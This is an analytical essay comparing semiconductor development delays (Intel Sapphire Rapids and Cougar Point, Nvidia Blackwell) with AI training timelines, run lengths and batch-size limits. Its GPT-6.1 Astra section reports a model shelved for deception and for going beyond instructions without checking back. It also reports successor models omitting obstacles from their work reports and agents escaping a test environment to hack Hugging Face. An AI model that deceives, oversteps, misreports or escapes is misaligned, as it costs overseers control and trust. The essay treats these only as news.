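*Postsilicon Verification* (Yang, 2010) describes validation before silicon, validation on silicon and production testing as "distinct but serialized". Much of the work within validation on silicon can still be done in parallel. A single team handling 500 sightings one by one, at ten days each, would have needed almost 14 years, while twenty teams could have finished in about eight months. The search for random faults is even easier to divide, since running tests on 100 chips finds them about 100 times as fast as running tests on one.

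More chips do not help with a fault that appears only after a system has run for a week without restarting. Faults that hide other faults are a bigger obstacle. If the memory connection fails at full speed, engineers cannot test whether the cores work properly when data arrives at that speed. A core that freezes after ten minutes hides any fault that takes an hour to appear. The team needs a workaround before it can continue, and if there isn't one, it has to wait for a new stepping.

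Suppose a chip has two faults that each take ten days to diagnose, and engineers cannot see the second until they have dealt with the first. New chips take 50 days, Koike's figure for hot lots in a conventional factory. Without a workaround, the team diagnoses the first fault, waits for new chips, then diagnoses the second and waits again, for a total of 120 days. With a workaround for the first fault, the team can diagnose both in 20 days and correct them in a single respin, which brings the total to 70 days. The workaround saves 50 days even though it never reaches customers.

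Engineers also have to test each new stepping from the beginning, because a correction can introduce a new error. They can reuse their tests and will probably get through the early steps quickly, but they cannot assume that everything that worked before still works. A late respin therefore means repeating a lot of work. When Intel changed Sapphire Rapids in mid-2022, it had to repeat validation on a product that had been about to ship in volume.

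### Choosing a fix

The cheapest fix is usually a change to firmware or microcode. Microcode consists of small programs inside the processor that carry out its more complicated instructions, and Intel can update it on chips that customers already own. A patch might make the processor wait a few cycles before a risky operation, or replace one instruction with a slower but safe sequence. Patches can change only what the designers made adjustable, and they often slow the processor somewhat.

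In mid-2023, after the launch, Intel halted shipments of some medium-sized Sapphire Rapids models because they could interrupt a system's normal operation under certain conditions. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel said it had not seen the problem with commercially available software. Intel used a firmware fix, and T0@st, in *Intel Resumes Shipments of Xeon Sapphire Rapids MCC SKUs, Following Firmware Fixes*, reported that deliveries restarted without new silicon.

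A company can also switch off the faulty feature, or sell the chip at a lower clock speed or a higher voltage. Whether customers accept this depends on their needs. A cloud company that writes its own software can avoid a broken feature more easily than a server maker with thousands of different customers. In July 2022, some of Intel's customers were already using early Sapphire Rapids chips, and Tom's Hardware suggested that some features might have been disabled on them.

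Engineers can test a correction in the laboratory by editing a single chip with a focused ion beam, which cuts through a wire or, with the help of a gas, deposits metal to make a new connection. This takes hours or days per chip and works only for small wiring changes, so it is useless for production. But engineers can find out within a week or so whether a planned fix works, before the company pays for new masks. An edited chip can also let blocked tests proceed while the factory makes the next stepping.

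A respin is the only way to correct a fault that none of these methods can handle. Engineers group corrections into one respin, but they cannot wait too long if a fault is blocking tests that may reveal others. The steppings from E2 to E5 suggest that even after Intel believed the design was nearly finished, it kept finding problems it could not leave in the product.

The delays were expensive. Gelsinger and Zinsner reported that charges for Sapphire Rapids chips made before qualification, together with lower revenue, left Intel's gross margin six percentage points below its forecast for the second quarter of 2022. Intel continued developing later products, and by July 2022 it had taped out the first stepping of Granite Rapids, a processor planned for 2024, and expected to power it on within the quarter.

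### How much emulation and AI can shorten

Emulation saves time mostly by getting the laboratory ready before the chips arrive. IBM ran its POWER8 test programs on an emulator first, which exposed mistakes in the tests and about 1% of the bugs IBM found before the chips were made. The engineers also rehearsed switching on the processor. When a test failed on a real chip, they tried to reproduce the failure on the emulator, where they could see far more signals. They first had to shorten the test, because the emulator was more than a million times slower than the chip.

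About 1% of POWER8's bugs remained for the post-silicon phase. IBM found half of those in the first three months, even though it spent much of the first two months dealing with unstable hardware and screening out defective chips. This was a good result for a chip with over five billion transistors, and it suggests that thorough preparation can keep the number of faults in first silicon manageable.

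Rivera drew a similar lesson from Sapphire Rapids, telling Clark that Intel should have spent more time on simulation and had let its skills in this area weaken. Finding the faults earlier would also have given Intel the chance to simplify the product by removing features. She thought the company had put too many innovations into one processor. Companies that use AI to attempt harder designs risk the same mistake, because AI makes it easier to add a feature without making it easier to test on silicon how that feature interacts with all the others.

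The evidence on AI debugging is better for simulated chips than for real ones. When Verkor's agent debugged its processor, it could search a complete recording of the signals. In a laboratory, an agent would have the same hundred signals as a human engineer. It could still help a lot by comparing thousands of failure reports, grouping those with a common cause, and choosing the next experiment at any hour. Work on Jalapeño moved quickly during its first month in the laboratory, but OpenAI has not published how much of that speed came from AI.

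The QED results allow a rough estimate of how much time better debugging could save. In the 29-month example, bring-up and validation take four months. Suppose five faults block testing one after another and each takes ten days to diagnose, as on POWER8, for a total of 50 days. If a tool could diagnose each fault in nine hours, all five would take about two days, and the four months would fall to less than two and a half. This assumes every fault has a workaround. If one needs new silicon before testing can continue, the wait for the factory would use up all the time the tool had saved.

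## Nvidia Blackwell: a late mask change on a yearly release schedule

Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, also had to correct the design of its Blackwell GPUs shortly before mass production, but it recovered within months. It announced this generation in March 2024 and aims to release new AI chips every year, although a generation probably takes about three years to develop. Blackwell and its successors are therefore a test of whether fixed delays still limit a company that works on several generations at once.

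### From announcement to mass production

In May 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that Blackwell would start shipping in the second quarter, according to Quartz. By the end of Nvidia's second quarter, on 28 July, the company had sent samples to customers, but volume production was still months away.

In early August, the news site The Information reported that a design flaw would delay Blackwell by three months or more. Nvidia confirmed part of this on 28 August. According to the quarterly results in Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2024), the company had changed a GPU mask to improve yield. It would start raising production in its fourth quarter (late October to late January) and expected to sell several billion dollars' worth of Blackwell products in that quarter. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Nvidia had earlier promised the first shipments for the second half of the year,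 so it was just on time by that measure, though several months late compared with what Huang had said in May.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed* quotes Huang as saying in October that the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault, and that the chip worked but its yield was low as a result. ITPro's *Jensen Huang just issued a big update on Nvidia's Blackwell chip flaws* reported that mass production would resume late that month.

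Customers were mainly waiting for complete racks with 72 GPUs each. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* reported that the racks' delivery date had moved from early November to January, then back to the first week of December, leaving a planned delay of about a month. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia sold about $11 billion of Blackwell products, well above its August forecast.

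### What went wrong

Nvidia has confirmed very little about the cause. It said that it made a design error that reduced yield, and that it corrected the error by changing a GPU mask. Huang also said the chip had needed no functional changes.

A functional fault makes every chip misbehave in the same way, while a yield fault ruins some chips and leaves the rest fully working. If 80% of the chips should work but only 40% do, the company gets half as many working chips from the same wafers, but it can still ship them. Nvidia shipped samples before it announced the mask change, so they probably came from the low-yielding version.

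Nvidia also wrote down the value of its stock of low-yielding Blackwell material. This was one of two main reasons the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in the second quarter. On revenue of $30 billion, the fall was worth about $1 billion, so the flaw cost Nvidia less than that in the quarter, not counting any delayed sales.

Unnamed sources gave more detail about the cause. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, traced the main problem to the packaging. A Blackwell package joins two large GPU dies and several stacks of memory on an interposer, a thin base that carries signals between them. Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L, a TSMC method in which the interposer is mostly organic material, with small pieces of silicon called bridge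 dies where the connections are densest. Silicon and organic material expand by different amounts when heated, so the package can warp. TSMC also has to place the bridges very precisely, because the link between the two GPU dies carries 10 terabytes a second.

Patel and colleagues had heard rumours that Nvidia needed to redesign the bridge dies. Other rumours concerned the top few wiring layers of the GPU and the bumps, the tiny solder contacts that connect it to the interposer. Nvidia described a change to the "GPU mask", which fits the top wiring layers better, since bridge dies have their own masks. But Nvidia could have changed both.

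TrendForce relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that the fault was an instability in the metal layers and that Nvidia and TSMC had resolved it by July. The newspaper's sources said the chip didn't need a new tape-out because the problem arose in the wiring stages. They presumably meant a full tape-out, since changing even one mask requires a new layout for that layer. A forum post, *Why the Blackwell delay?*, quotes a news report in which people familiar with the chip said TSMC would have to make another test run before mass production, which would also be consistent with a change to the wiring alone.

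The mask change was only one cause of the shortage. TSMC also did not have enough CoWoS-L capacity and was converting older packaging lines while it built a new plant. Nvidia and TSMC had aimed for more than a million chips a quarter. Even if the GPU had needed no mask change, Nvidia would probably have missed its production targets in 2024. Patel and colleagues expected the problems to reduce volumes more than they delayed the first shipments.

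### How new wiring saves time

A factory makes the transistors first and then builds the wiring above them, with the finest wires at the bottom and the thickest at the top. If only the wiring needs correcting, the factory can start from wafers that already have finished transistors. Some companies plan for this by holding part of the first batch before the wiring stages until engineers have tested the first chips. During volume production, a company doesn't need to plan ahead, because the factory always has wafers that haven't reached the wiring stages.

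Suppose a chip has 80 mask layers, half of them for wiring, and every layer takes the same time. The table starts from Koike's figures for a conventional factory.

| Where the wafers start | Layers left | Ordinary lots | Hot lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare silicon | 80 | 120 days | 50 days |
| Finished transistors | 40 | 60 days | 25 days |
| Just below the top ten layers | 10 | 15 days | 6 days |

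New masks add one or two weeks in each case, so when a change affects only the top layers, making the masks can take as long as processing the wafers. Starting from finished transistors would cut the respin in the 29-month example from five months to three. If only the top ten layers changed, the respin would take about a month and a half.

A wiring change can also save most of the wafers already in the factory. If a company starts 5,000 wafers a month and each takes four months, the factory holds 20,000 of them. About 10,000 have not reached the wiring, so they can take a new pattern for any wiring layer. If only the top ten layers change, 17,500 can take the new pattern. Once the first of these wafers are finished, the rest follow at the normal rate, so the company does not have to build up production again. After a change to the transistors, it would have to scrap all 20,000 or accept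 the old design's yield.

However, a metal-only respin cannot add or resize transistors. Designers often scatter spare transistors across a chip so that they can later fix small logic errors by changing only the wiring. These spares don't help if a whole block needs a different design.

Blackwell's dates fit a metal-only respin. If Nvidia sent the new layout to the mask shop at the end of July, and masks took two weeks and wafers 120 days, a full respin in ordinary lots would have left the factory around 11 December and still needed packaging and assembly into racks. Culpium's sources expected the racks in the first week of December. But the dates don't rule out a full respin, because Nvidia could have used hot lots or filled the first racks with good chips from the low-yielding version.

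### Intel's three-week correction

The clearest example of a quick wiring fix is Intel's Cougar Point, a 2011 chipset (a support chip that connects the processor to disks and other devices). Computers containing it went on sale on 9 January. On 31 January, Intel announced that some of the chipset's disk connections could degrade over time, and that it had stopped shipments and begun manufacturing a corrected version.

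Shimpi (2011), in *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug*, traced the fault to a transistor that received too high a voltage, which could make its leakage current grow over the years. The transistor was an unneeded leftover from an earlier design. Reusing old blocks usually reduces the risk of faults, but here it introduced one. Intel fixed the fault by cutting off the voltage to the transistor.

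The change affected only the upper metal layers, and Intel could apply it to many chips already in production, according to The Register's *Intel shakes off $1bn chipset flaw* (2011). Intel's engineers had confirmed the fault about a week before the announcement. Intel first promised corrected chips for late February, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel Shipping Revised Cougar Point Next Week* (2011) reported a new date of 14 February, about three weeks after the fault was confirmed. The stepping changed from B2 to B3, which matches the convention that a new number means a wiring change. Intel told customers to expect very little retesting.

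Although the respin was quick, the fault was expensive because Intel found it so late. Intel had shipped nearly eight million of the chipsets, and most were already soldered onto circuit boards. It expected to spend $700 million on repairs and replacements, or almost $90 per chipset, and to lose $300 million in revenue. Intel's *CFO Commentary on First-Quarter 2011 Results* (2011) later reported that the company had recovered without any effect on revenue, though the fault reduced its gross margin for the quarter by about three percentage points.

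### Three generations at once

The best argument against treating long development times as a cap on progress is that companies overlap the development of their products. If a chip takes 36 months to develop, a company with three teams can release one every 12 months, and a fault that delays one team by three months need not delay the other two.

But each team has to begin with what the company knows at the time. Let T be the development time, R the release interval, and d the time a product must spend in use before it teaches its designers anything important. A chip that comes out g generations later goes on sale g × R months after the original product, so its development begins g × R − T months after it. For the lesson to be available from the start, that has to be at least d months. This gives

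g ≥ (T + d) / R

with g rounded up to a whole number. If T is 36 months, R is 12 and the lesson is available on the day of release, g is 3. The two intervening generations are already in development when the original product comes out. The table shows what happens if the company changes only the release interval.

| Release interval | Generations in development at once | First generation that can use the lesson from the start | Months between the two products |
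|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1 | Next | 36 |
| 18 months | 2 | Second | 36 |
| 12 months | 3 | Third | 36 |
| 6 months | 6 | Sixth | 36 |

Releasing chips six times as often does not shorten the wait in the last column. The wait gets longer if customers need six months of use to discover a problem. With yearly releases, (36 + 6) / 12 = 3.5, so the lesson can't be applied until the fourth generation, 48 months after the original product.

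On a fixed yearly schedule, shortening development gets lessons into products sooner, but only in steps of a year. In the 29-month example, the third generation is the first that can use a lesson from the start of its development, so the lesson reaches a product after 36 months. Making design ten times faster shortens the project to 15.5 months, and the second generation can then use the lesson, after 24 months. With instant design and no respin, the project takes nine months, and the next yearly product can use it. Shortening the project from 29 months to 25 would not let an earlier generation use the lesson, because the second generation would still start one month too soon.

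Overlapping generations also adds work and risk. Huang said that Nvidia had to design seven types of chip from scratch for a Blackwell computer and bring them all into production at the same time. If every generation needed seven new chips, three overlapping generations would mean 21 designs in progress. Engineers may also copy a faulty block into the next generation before anyone discovers the fault.

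### Nvidia's dates from 2024 to 2026

Nvidia does not publish when it starts developing its chips, so the 36 months are an assumption. That is somewhat longer than Jalapeño's 29 months and much shorter than Sapphire Rapids' roughly seven years. The table works backwards from the release dates.

| Product | Volume shipments | Start of development, if it takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | December 2024 | December 2021 |
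| Blackwell Ultra | About August 2025 | August 2022 |
| Vera Rubin | August 2026 | August 2023 |
| Rubin Ultra | Planned for the second half of 2027 | Second half of 2024 |

Blackwell Ultra is an improved version of Blackwell with more memory. In August 2024, four months before the first Blackwell racks were due, Patel and colleagues reported that it would have up to 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU and up to 50% more computing performance. Customers' experience with Blackwell racks therefore did not influence these specifications.

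Vera Rubin, which combines the Rubin GPU with a new processor called Vera, is a better test because it is a new architecture. Huang announced Rubin by name in June 2024, six months before the first Blackwell racks reached customers. In August 2025, Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the factory was already making Rubin's chips. If Nvidia had started on Rubin only after Blackwell racks reached customers, it would have had eight months to design all of those chips, less time than OpenAI needed for Jalapeño alone.

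Rubin Ultra would be the third product after Blackwell, but on these dates its development would begin slightly too early to draw on experience with Blackwell racks. Nvidia's releases do not come exactly 12 months apart, and Blackwell Ultra followed Blackwell after only about eight. If development takes 36 months, the first product that could use experience with Blackwell racks from the start would arrive in December 2027 or later. That date does not depend on whether Blackwell Ultra counts as a separate generation.

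Overlap did protect the release schedule, as Blackwell's late mask change does not seem to have delayed its successor, Rubin. Nvidia had planned Rubin for the second half of 2026. In July, Huang denied reports that manufacturing problems could delay it, according to *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay* (Hsiao, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported in August that shipments were beginning, which supports his denial.

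Rubin also sold faster than Blackwell had. It brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), compared with Blackwell's $11 billion. Because Nvidia had grown so much in the meantime, Rubin's share of total revenue was smaller, about 17% compared with 28%.

Nvidia's dates fit the formula but don't prove it, because the start dates are missing. By overlapping its generations, the company has cut the time between new products to about a year or less. Development of every product it had released by the end of 2026 began before it could learn from Blackwell's use in customers' data centres.

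### Lessons that arrive in time

A lesson that arrives after development has begun can still be useful, but how useful depends on what the team can still change. Suppose that 14 of the 36 months come after tape-out, as in the 29-month example, which leaves 22 for design. When a chip goes on sale, next year's chip will have taped out two months earlier. The chip due in two years will have 10 months of design left, and only the chip due in three years will have all 22.

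The next table compares several kinds of change. Its lead times are rough estimates based on this example, the wiring calculation above, and an air-cooled rack that Nvidia planned in 2024 as a partial substitute for its delayed products. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia was trying to ship that rack within six months of starting the design.

| Change | Time needed before release | First product that can benefit, with yearly releases |
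|---|---|---|
| Software or firmware | Days to weeks | The same product |
| Wiring only | 1.5 to 3 months | The same product, as a new stepping |
| Rack or cooling | About 6 months | Next year's product |
| One block of the chip, before tape-out | More than 14 months | The second product |
| Overall architecture | 36 months | The third product |

Nvidia found Blackwell's flaw early, before volume shipments began, and corrected it in the same product. Blackwell Ultra used the same packaging method and went into volume production about a year after Nvidia announced the mask change, so Nvidia had time to apply the lesson to that product too.

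Engineers probably carried over even more from the racks. In 2024 Patel and colleagues listed problems with power delivery, overheating, leaking cooling connectors and complicated circuit boards in the first Blackwell racks, which drew about 125 kilowatts each. A Vera Rubin rack also has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so engineers could reuse much of what they had learned about assembling and cooling Blackwell racks, even though they had settled the design of Rubin's chips much earlier. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, said on 1 December 2026 that customer deliveries began only a month after the first production rack, and that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month (reported in 박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*).

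These lessons may be less useful for Rubin Ultra, which is due to use a new type of rack called Kyber. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reported rumours in July that Kyber had slipped from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, but Huang did not directly address the Kyber rumour.

Companies can also learn from samples before a product goes on sale. In the 29-month example, the first chips reach the laboratory nine months before release. This makes d equal to −9, and (36 − 9) / 12 is 2.25. The third generation is still the first that can use the lessons from the start of its design, but the second has 19 of its 22 months of design left instead of 10. If samples arrived a full year before release, the second generation could also use the lessons from the start.

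Engineers can learn a lot from samples about speed, power and design errors, but much less about yield in mass production, as Nvidia found with Blackwell, or about faults that develop over years of use. Cougar Point had passed Intel's tests and those of its customers before one computer maker tested it more intensively and found high error rates. A company can't learn from any number of samples how customers will use a chip a year after they buy it, although a company that designs chips for its own AI models can study those models without waiting.

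A finished chip can also speed up the design of its successors by running simulations or AI design tools. It comes too late to help next year's product, which has already taped out. If it made all remaining design work twice as fast, it would save five months on the product due in two years and 11 months on the one due in three. Both would still need 14 months after tape-out.

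## OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and the length of training runs: the closest parallel in AI research

Like chip designers, AI companies spend months making something they can fully test only when it is nearly finished, though they have no factory to wait for. In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns.

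Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the model because it was too deceptive by the company's standards and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*. These were serious faults in a model meant to work alone. Its main improvement over its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was supposed to be in handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*.

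OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. A hot lot also spends 50 days in a conventional factory, by Koike's figures, so OpenAI had a replacement on sale in about the time a chip company needs just to get new wafers.

### How far this resembles a respin

Companies train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, which has traditionally taken the longest, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A full respin would correspond to starting again from pre-training.

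It is unclear whether OpenAI did that. It could also have given GPT-6.1 Astra more training, or it could already have had GPT-6.2 in development. A fresh start seems least likely, because 50 days is very short for pre-training, further training and safety tests. The *GPT-6.2 Astra* entry in the software directory TrustList gives the model's knowledge cutoff (roughly the date of the newest information in its training data) as 18 May 2026, four months before the cancellation. If OpenAI had started again in October, it would probably have used newer data, though it could have reused an old dataset.

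OpenAI still released two cheaper models from the 6.1 generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). When early testers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task, OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. A chip company can change firmware that late, but it can't change the silicon.

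The next table matches corrections to a chip with the closest corrections to a model. The chip times come from the earlier examples, and the model times are rough estimates.

| Correction to a chip | Time | Closest correction to a model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware or microcode | Days to weeks | New instructions or filters around the model | Hours to days |
| Metal-only respin | 1.5 to 3 months | Further training from a saved copy | Days to weeks |
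| Full respin | About 5 months | New training run from the start | Several months |

OpenAI has used the quickest kind of correction on GPT-6.2 by giving it extra instructions, which, like a firmware patch, leave the underlying fault in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published on the day of release, says that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that the extra instructions, which are used in Codex, greatly reduce these omissions.

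Safety testing also takes time. On 7 August, OpenAI said it was expanding its tests of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model came out on 3 September, almost four weeks later. The company also paused much of its model development for two weeks after other OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the journalist Deepa Seetharaman.

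Some of these checks come well before release. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. With more machines, OpenAI can run more tests at once, but it still has to wait for the results and test the model again after any correction. Chip companies likewise have to test every new stepping and wait for the results.

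### How long training runs last

The research group Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time by the total calculation used to train it. The length of their training runs had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expected runs to stop getting longer once they reached about nine months, because a company that wants a longer run would do better to wait and start later.

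Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explain why. Suppose a company has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it starts early, its chips have longer to work. If it starts late, it can buy better chips and use better training methods. Let L be the length of the run in years and g the yearly growth rate of hardware and methods combined. The useful computing the company gets for its money is then proportional to

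L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35 times. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length is about 8.6 months. The same formula shows how much a company loses by choosing a different length:

| Length of run | Useful computing, compared with the best length |
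|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% |
| 4 months | 80% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

An AI company can therefore cut its training run from almost nine months to four and lose only a fifth of the useful computing. A chip company can't shorten fabrication this way, because a wafer with half its layers is worthless. The length of a training run is largely an economic decision and is much less fixed than fabrication time.

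Faster progress also shortens the best length for a training run. If training methods became ten times more efficient each year instead of three times, perhaps because AI was doing more of the research, the best length would fall to 4.6 months. If their efficiency only doubled each year, it would rise to about 12 months. Making AI researchers faster therefore gives companies a reason to train for less time, although it doesn't shorten a wafer's raw process time.

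Sevilla and colleagues give limits ranging from 6.5 months to 3.6 years, depending on which kinds of progress they include. In May 2026 they added a case in which a company keeps buying new chips during the run but can't change its training method, and got a limit of 10.2 months. With Epoch AI's newer rates for hardware and methods, and the 2022 rate for growth in spending, their formula gives a little under seven months.

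Companies may not choose the length of a training run this way. New chips come out only every year or so, and a company that already owns thousands of older ones will usually keep using them. It may also care more about beating a competitor to market than about how much computing it gets per dollar. Sevilla and colleagues note that a company renting a small share of a large cloud would do best to wait until shortly before its deadline, then train briefly on many more chips.

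Epoch AI estimated that run lengths would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. With run lengths growing 1.4 times a year, that implies runs of about seven months in autumn 2026. OpenAI's release dates allow a rough check. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, planned GPT-6.1 for October and released GPT-6.2 in November, so if each had needed its own seven-month run, the runs would have overlapped. More likely, at least some of these models share their pre-training.

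GPT-6.2's knowledge cutoff suggests that its main training run was shorter than the trend would predict. Only six months passed between the cutoff on 18 May and the release, and that time also had to cover further training and safety tests. If the main run began after the cutoff, it probably lasted five months at most. But OpenAI could have begun earlier and added new data along the way, so this is weak evidence that runs have stopped getting longer.

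Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Once runs stop getting longer, companies can keep compute growing at the same rate only by adding chips faster, and this works only if training can be split efficiently across the extra chips.

### Why extra chips stop helping

A model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each training step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, works out how to change every parameter to reduce the errors, and adjusts the parameters slightly. The next step starts from the updated parameters, so step 1,000 can't begin until step 999 has finished.

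Within a step, different chips can process different examples at the same time. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how to change the parameters, which lets the company take bigger steps and therefore fewer of them. But once the estimate is reliable, more examples barely change it. The batch size at which this happens is called the critical batch size. A common approximation for the number of steps is

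steps = S × (1 + C / B)

where S is the smallest number of steps that could work with unlimited batches, C is the critical batch size and B is the batch size the company uses.

Suppose S is 250,000 and each step takes 20 seconds. At the critical batch size, the run needs 500,000 steps, which take 10 million seconds, or 116 days. By coincidence, that is close to Koike's 120 days for an ordinary wafer. The table shows how the run changes if the company enlarges the batch and adds chips in proportion, so that each step still takes 20 seconds.

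| Batch size | Chips needed | Steps | Length of run | Total examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical size | 1× | 500,000 | 116 days | 1× |
| 2 times larger | 2× | 375,000 | 87 days | 1.5× |
| 4 times larger | 4× | 312,500 | 72 days | 2.5× |
| 16 times larger | 16× | 265,625 | 61 days | 8.5× |

Even with 16 times as many chips, the company doesn't quite halve the time the run takes, and it processes 8.5 times as many examples to reach the same result. The critical batch size tends to grow during training, so companies can enlarge the batch as they go, but this only moves the limit and doesn't remove it.

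The company can also keep the batch the same and divide each step among more chips, but the chips then have to exchange results before the next step. Suppose 16 of the 20 seconds are calculation and four are communication. With twice as many chips, the calculation takes eight seconds and the step takes 12, so the run lasts 69 days. With four times as many, it lasts 46 days. With unlimited chips it would still take 23 days, because the four seconds of communication remain. This is Amdahl's law again, and these estimates are optimistic, because communication usually takes longer as the number of chips grows.

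Engineers can reduce the time chips spend waiting for communication by sending one set of results while the chips calculate the next. They can also buy faster connections, which is one reason Nvidia joins 72 GPUs in a single rack. Calculation also has a minimum time, because data has to pass through a language model's many layers in order and then back again before each update to its parameters.

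Hardware failures also lengthen a run. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's logbook for OPT, an earlier language model that Meta trained on 128 connected servers. Breakdowns were so frequent that Meta could rarely train for more than a day or two without interruption. Larger clusters have more parts that can fail, so adding chips makes this problem worse unless the system can detect and replace faulty ones automatically.

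### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Companies use it to train agents such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Some training steps take far longer than 20 seconds because the agent writes its answer one piece at a time and may have to wait for a program to compile or a simulation to finish.

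Suppose a company trains an agent on software tasks that take eight hours each and wants to make 500 updates. If every update needs fresh attempts by the latest version of the model, training takes 4,000 hours, or 167 days. More chips would let the company run thousands of attempts at once, which makes each update better, but each attempt would still take eight hours. Chips that generate text faster would shorten each attempt, but not the time the agent spends waiting for other programs.

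Companies can avoid part of this delay by overlapping the attempts. If a new attempt starts every two hours, results also arrive every two hours, and the 500 updates take about 42 days. But the model changes four times during each attempt, so it is learning from the behaviour of an older version. If the results are too old, training may become unstable or less effective. Updates also come four times as often, but the effect of each one still takes eight hours to show up in a score. Nvidia's overlapping generations have the same limitation.

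Companies can also mix in short tasks, or score parts of a long task before the agent finishes. Scoring parts works well when they are easy to judge, but less well when a mistake in the first hour causes a failure in the eighth, or when an agent does good work all day and then misreports the result.

### Final runs and the experiments before them

Final runs are a small part of what AI companies spend on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had disclosed their spending when they went public:

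| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, to generating training data, and to models the companies never released. A cancelled model like GPT-6.1 Astra would belong in the last group.

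Denain and Wu's figures are uncertain. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training costs are hard to estimate. That figure is probably too low, because the total still includes research on those models. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs may account for a larger share of computation than of spending. All the figures cover periods that ended by late 2025, and reinforcement learning may have changed the shares since.

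A training run's share of spending is a poor guide to how long it takes. A final run that uses 10% of a year's computing takes five weeks on all of the company's chips but almost four months on a third of them. Halving OpenAI's final runs would have freed only about 5% of its research computing, but it could have brought each release forward by weeks.

Estimating the delay from experiments requires knowing which experiments depend on the results of others. Tests of separate ideas on small models can run at the same time. Tests of how ideas work together usually have to wait until researchers know which ones work alone. Companies also avoid paying for a large experiment until a small one looks promising. Running every size at once would avoid that wait but waste a lot of computing on bad ideas.

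Suppose a company has 200 ideas for improving its next model and tests each on a small model for a week. With enough chips, it can run all 200 tests in the same week, instead of spending almost four years running them one after another. It then tests the 20 best ideas on medium-sized models for three weeks and combines the best five in a six-week experiment. The final training run takes 17 weeks, and further training and safety tests take another eight. The whole sequence takes 35 weeks, or about eight months.

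If the company hired a thousand more researchers, they could propose better ideas and analyse the results faster. They could also write code that trains models more efficiently, which would shorten the runs. But they couldn't combine the five best ideas before knowing which five they were. In this example, the final run takes about half of the 35 weeks, though it may use only a tenth of the company's computing.

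Some of these steps can overlap. Researchers can use last year's model to develop methods for further training while the new model is still in pre-training, then adjust those methods when it is ready. They can also start small tests for the next generation during the current final run. This speeds up releases, but an idea that came from studying the finished model still has to go through the whole sequence. A large final run also takes chips away from experiments, so a company that is short of chips may have to delay the run or the experiments.

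### Inspecting, correcting and predicting a model

During a run, companies regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of all the model's parameters. If a server fails an hour after the last checkpoint, they lose an hour of work. They can also test a checkpoint like a finished model, and if training is going wrong, they can return to an earlier one and continue with different settings. Discovering a fault halfway through the 116-day run could save 58 days of useless training. A chip factory also inspects unfinished wafers, but it can't boot software on a processor whose wiring is incomplete.

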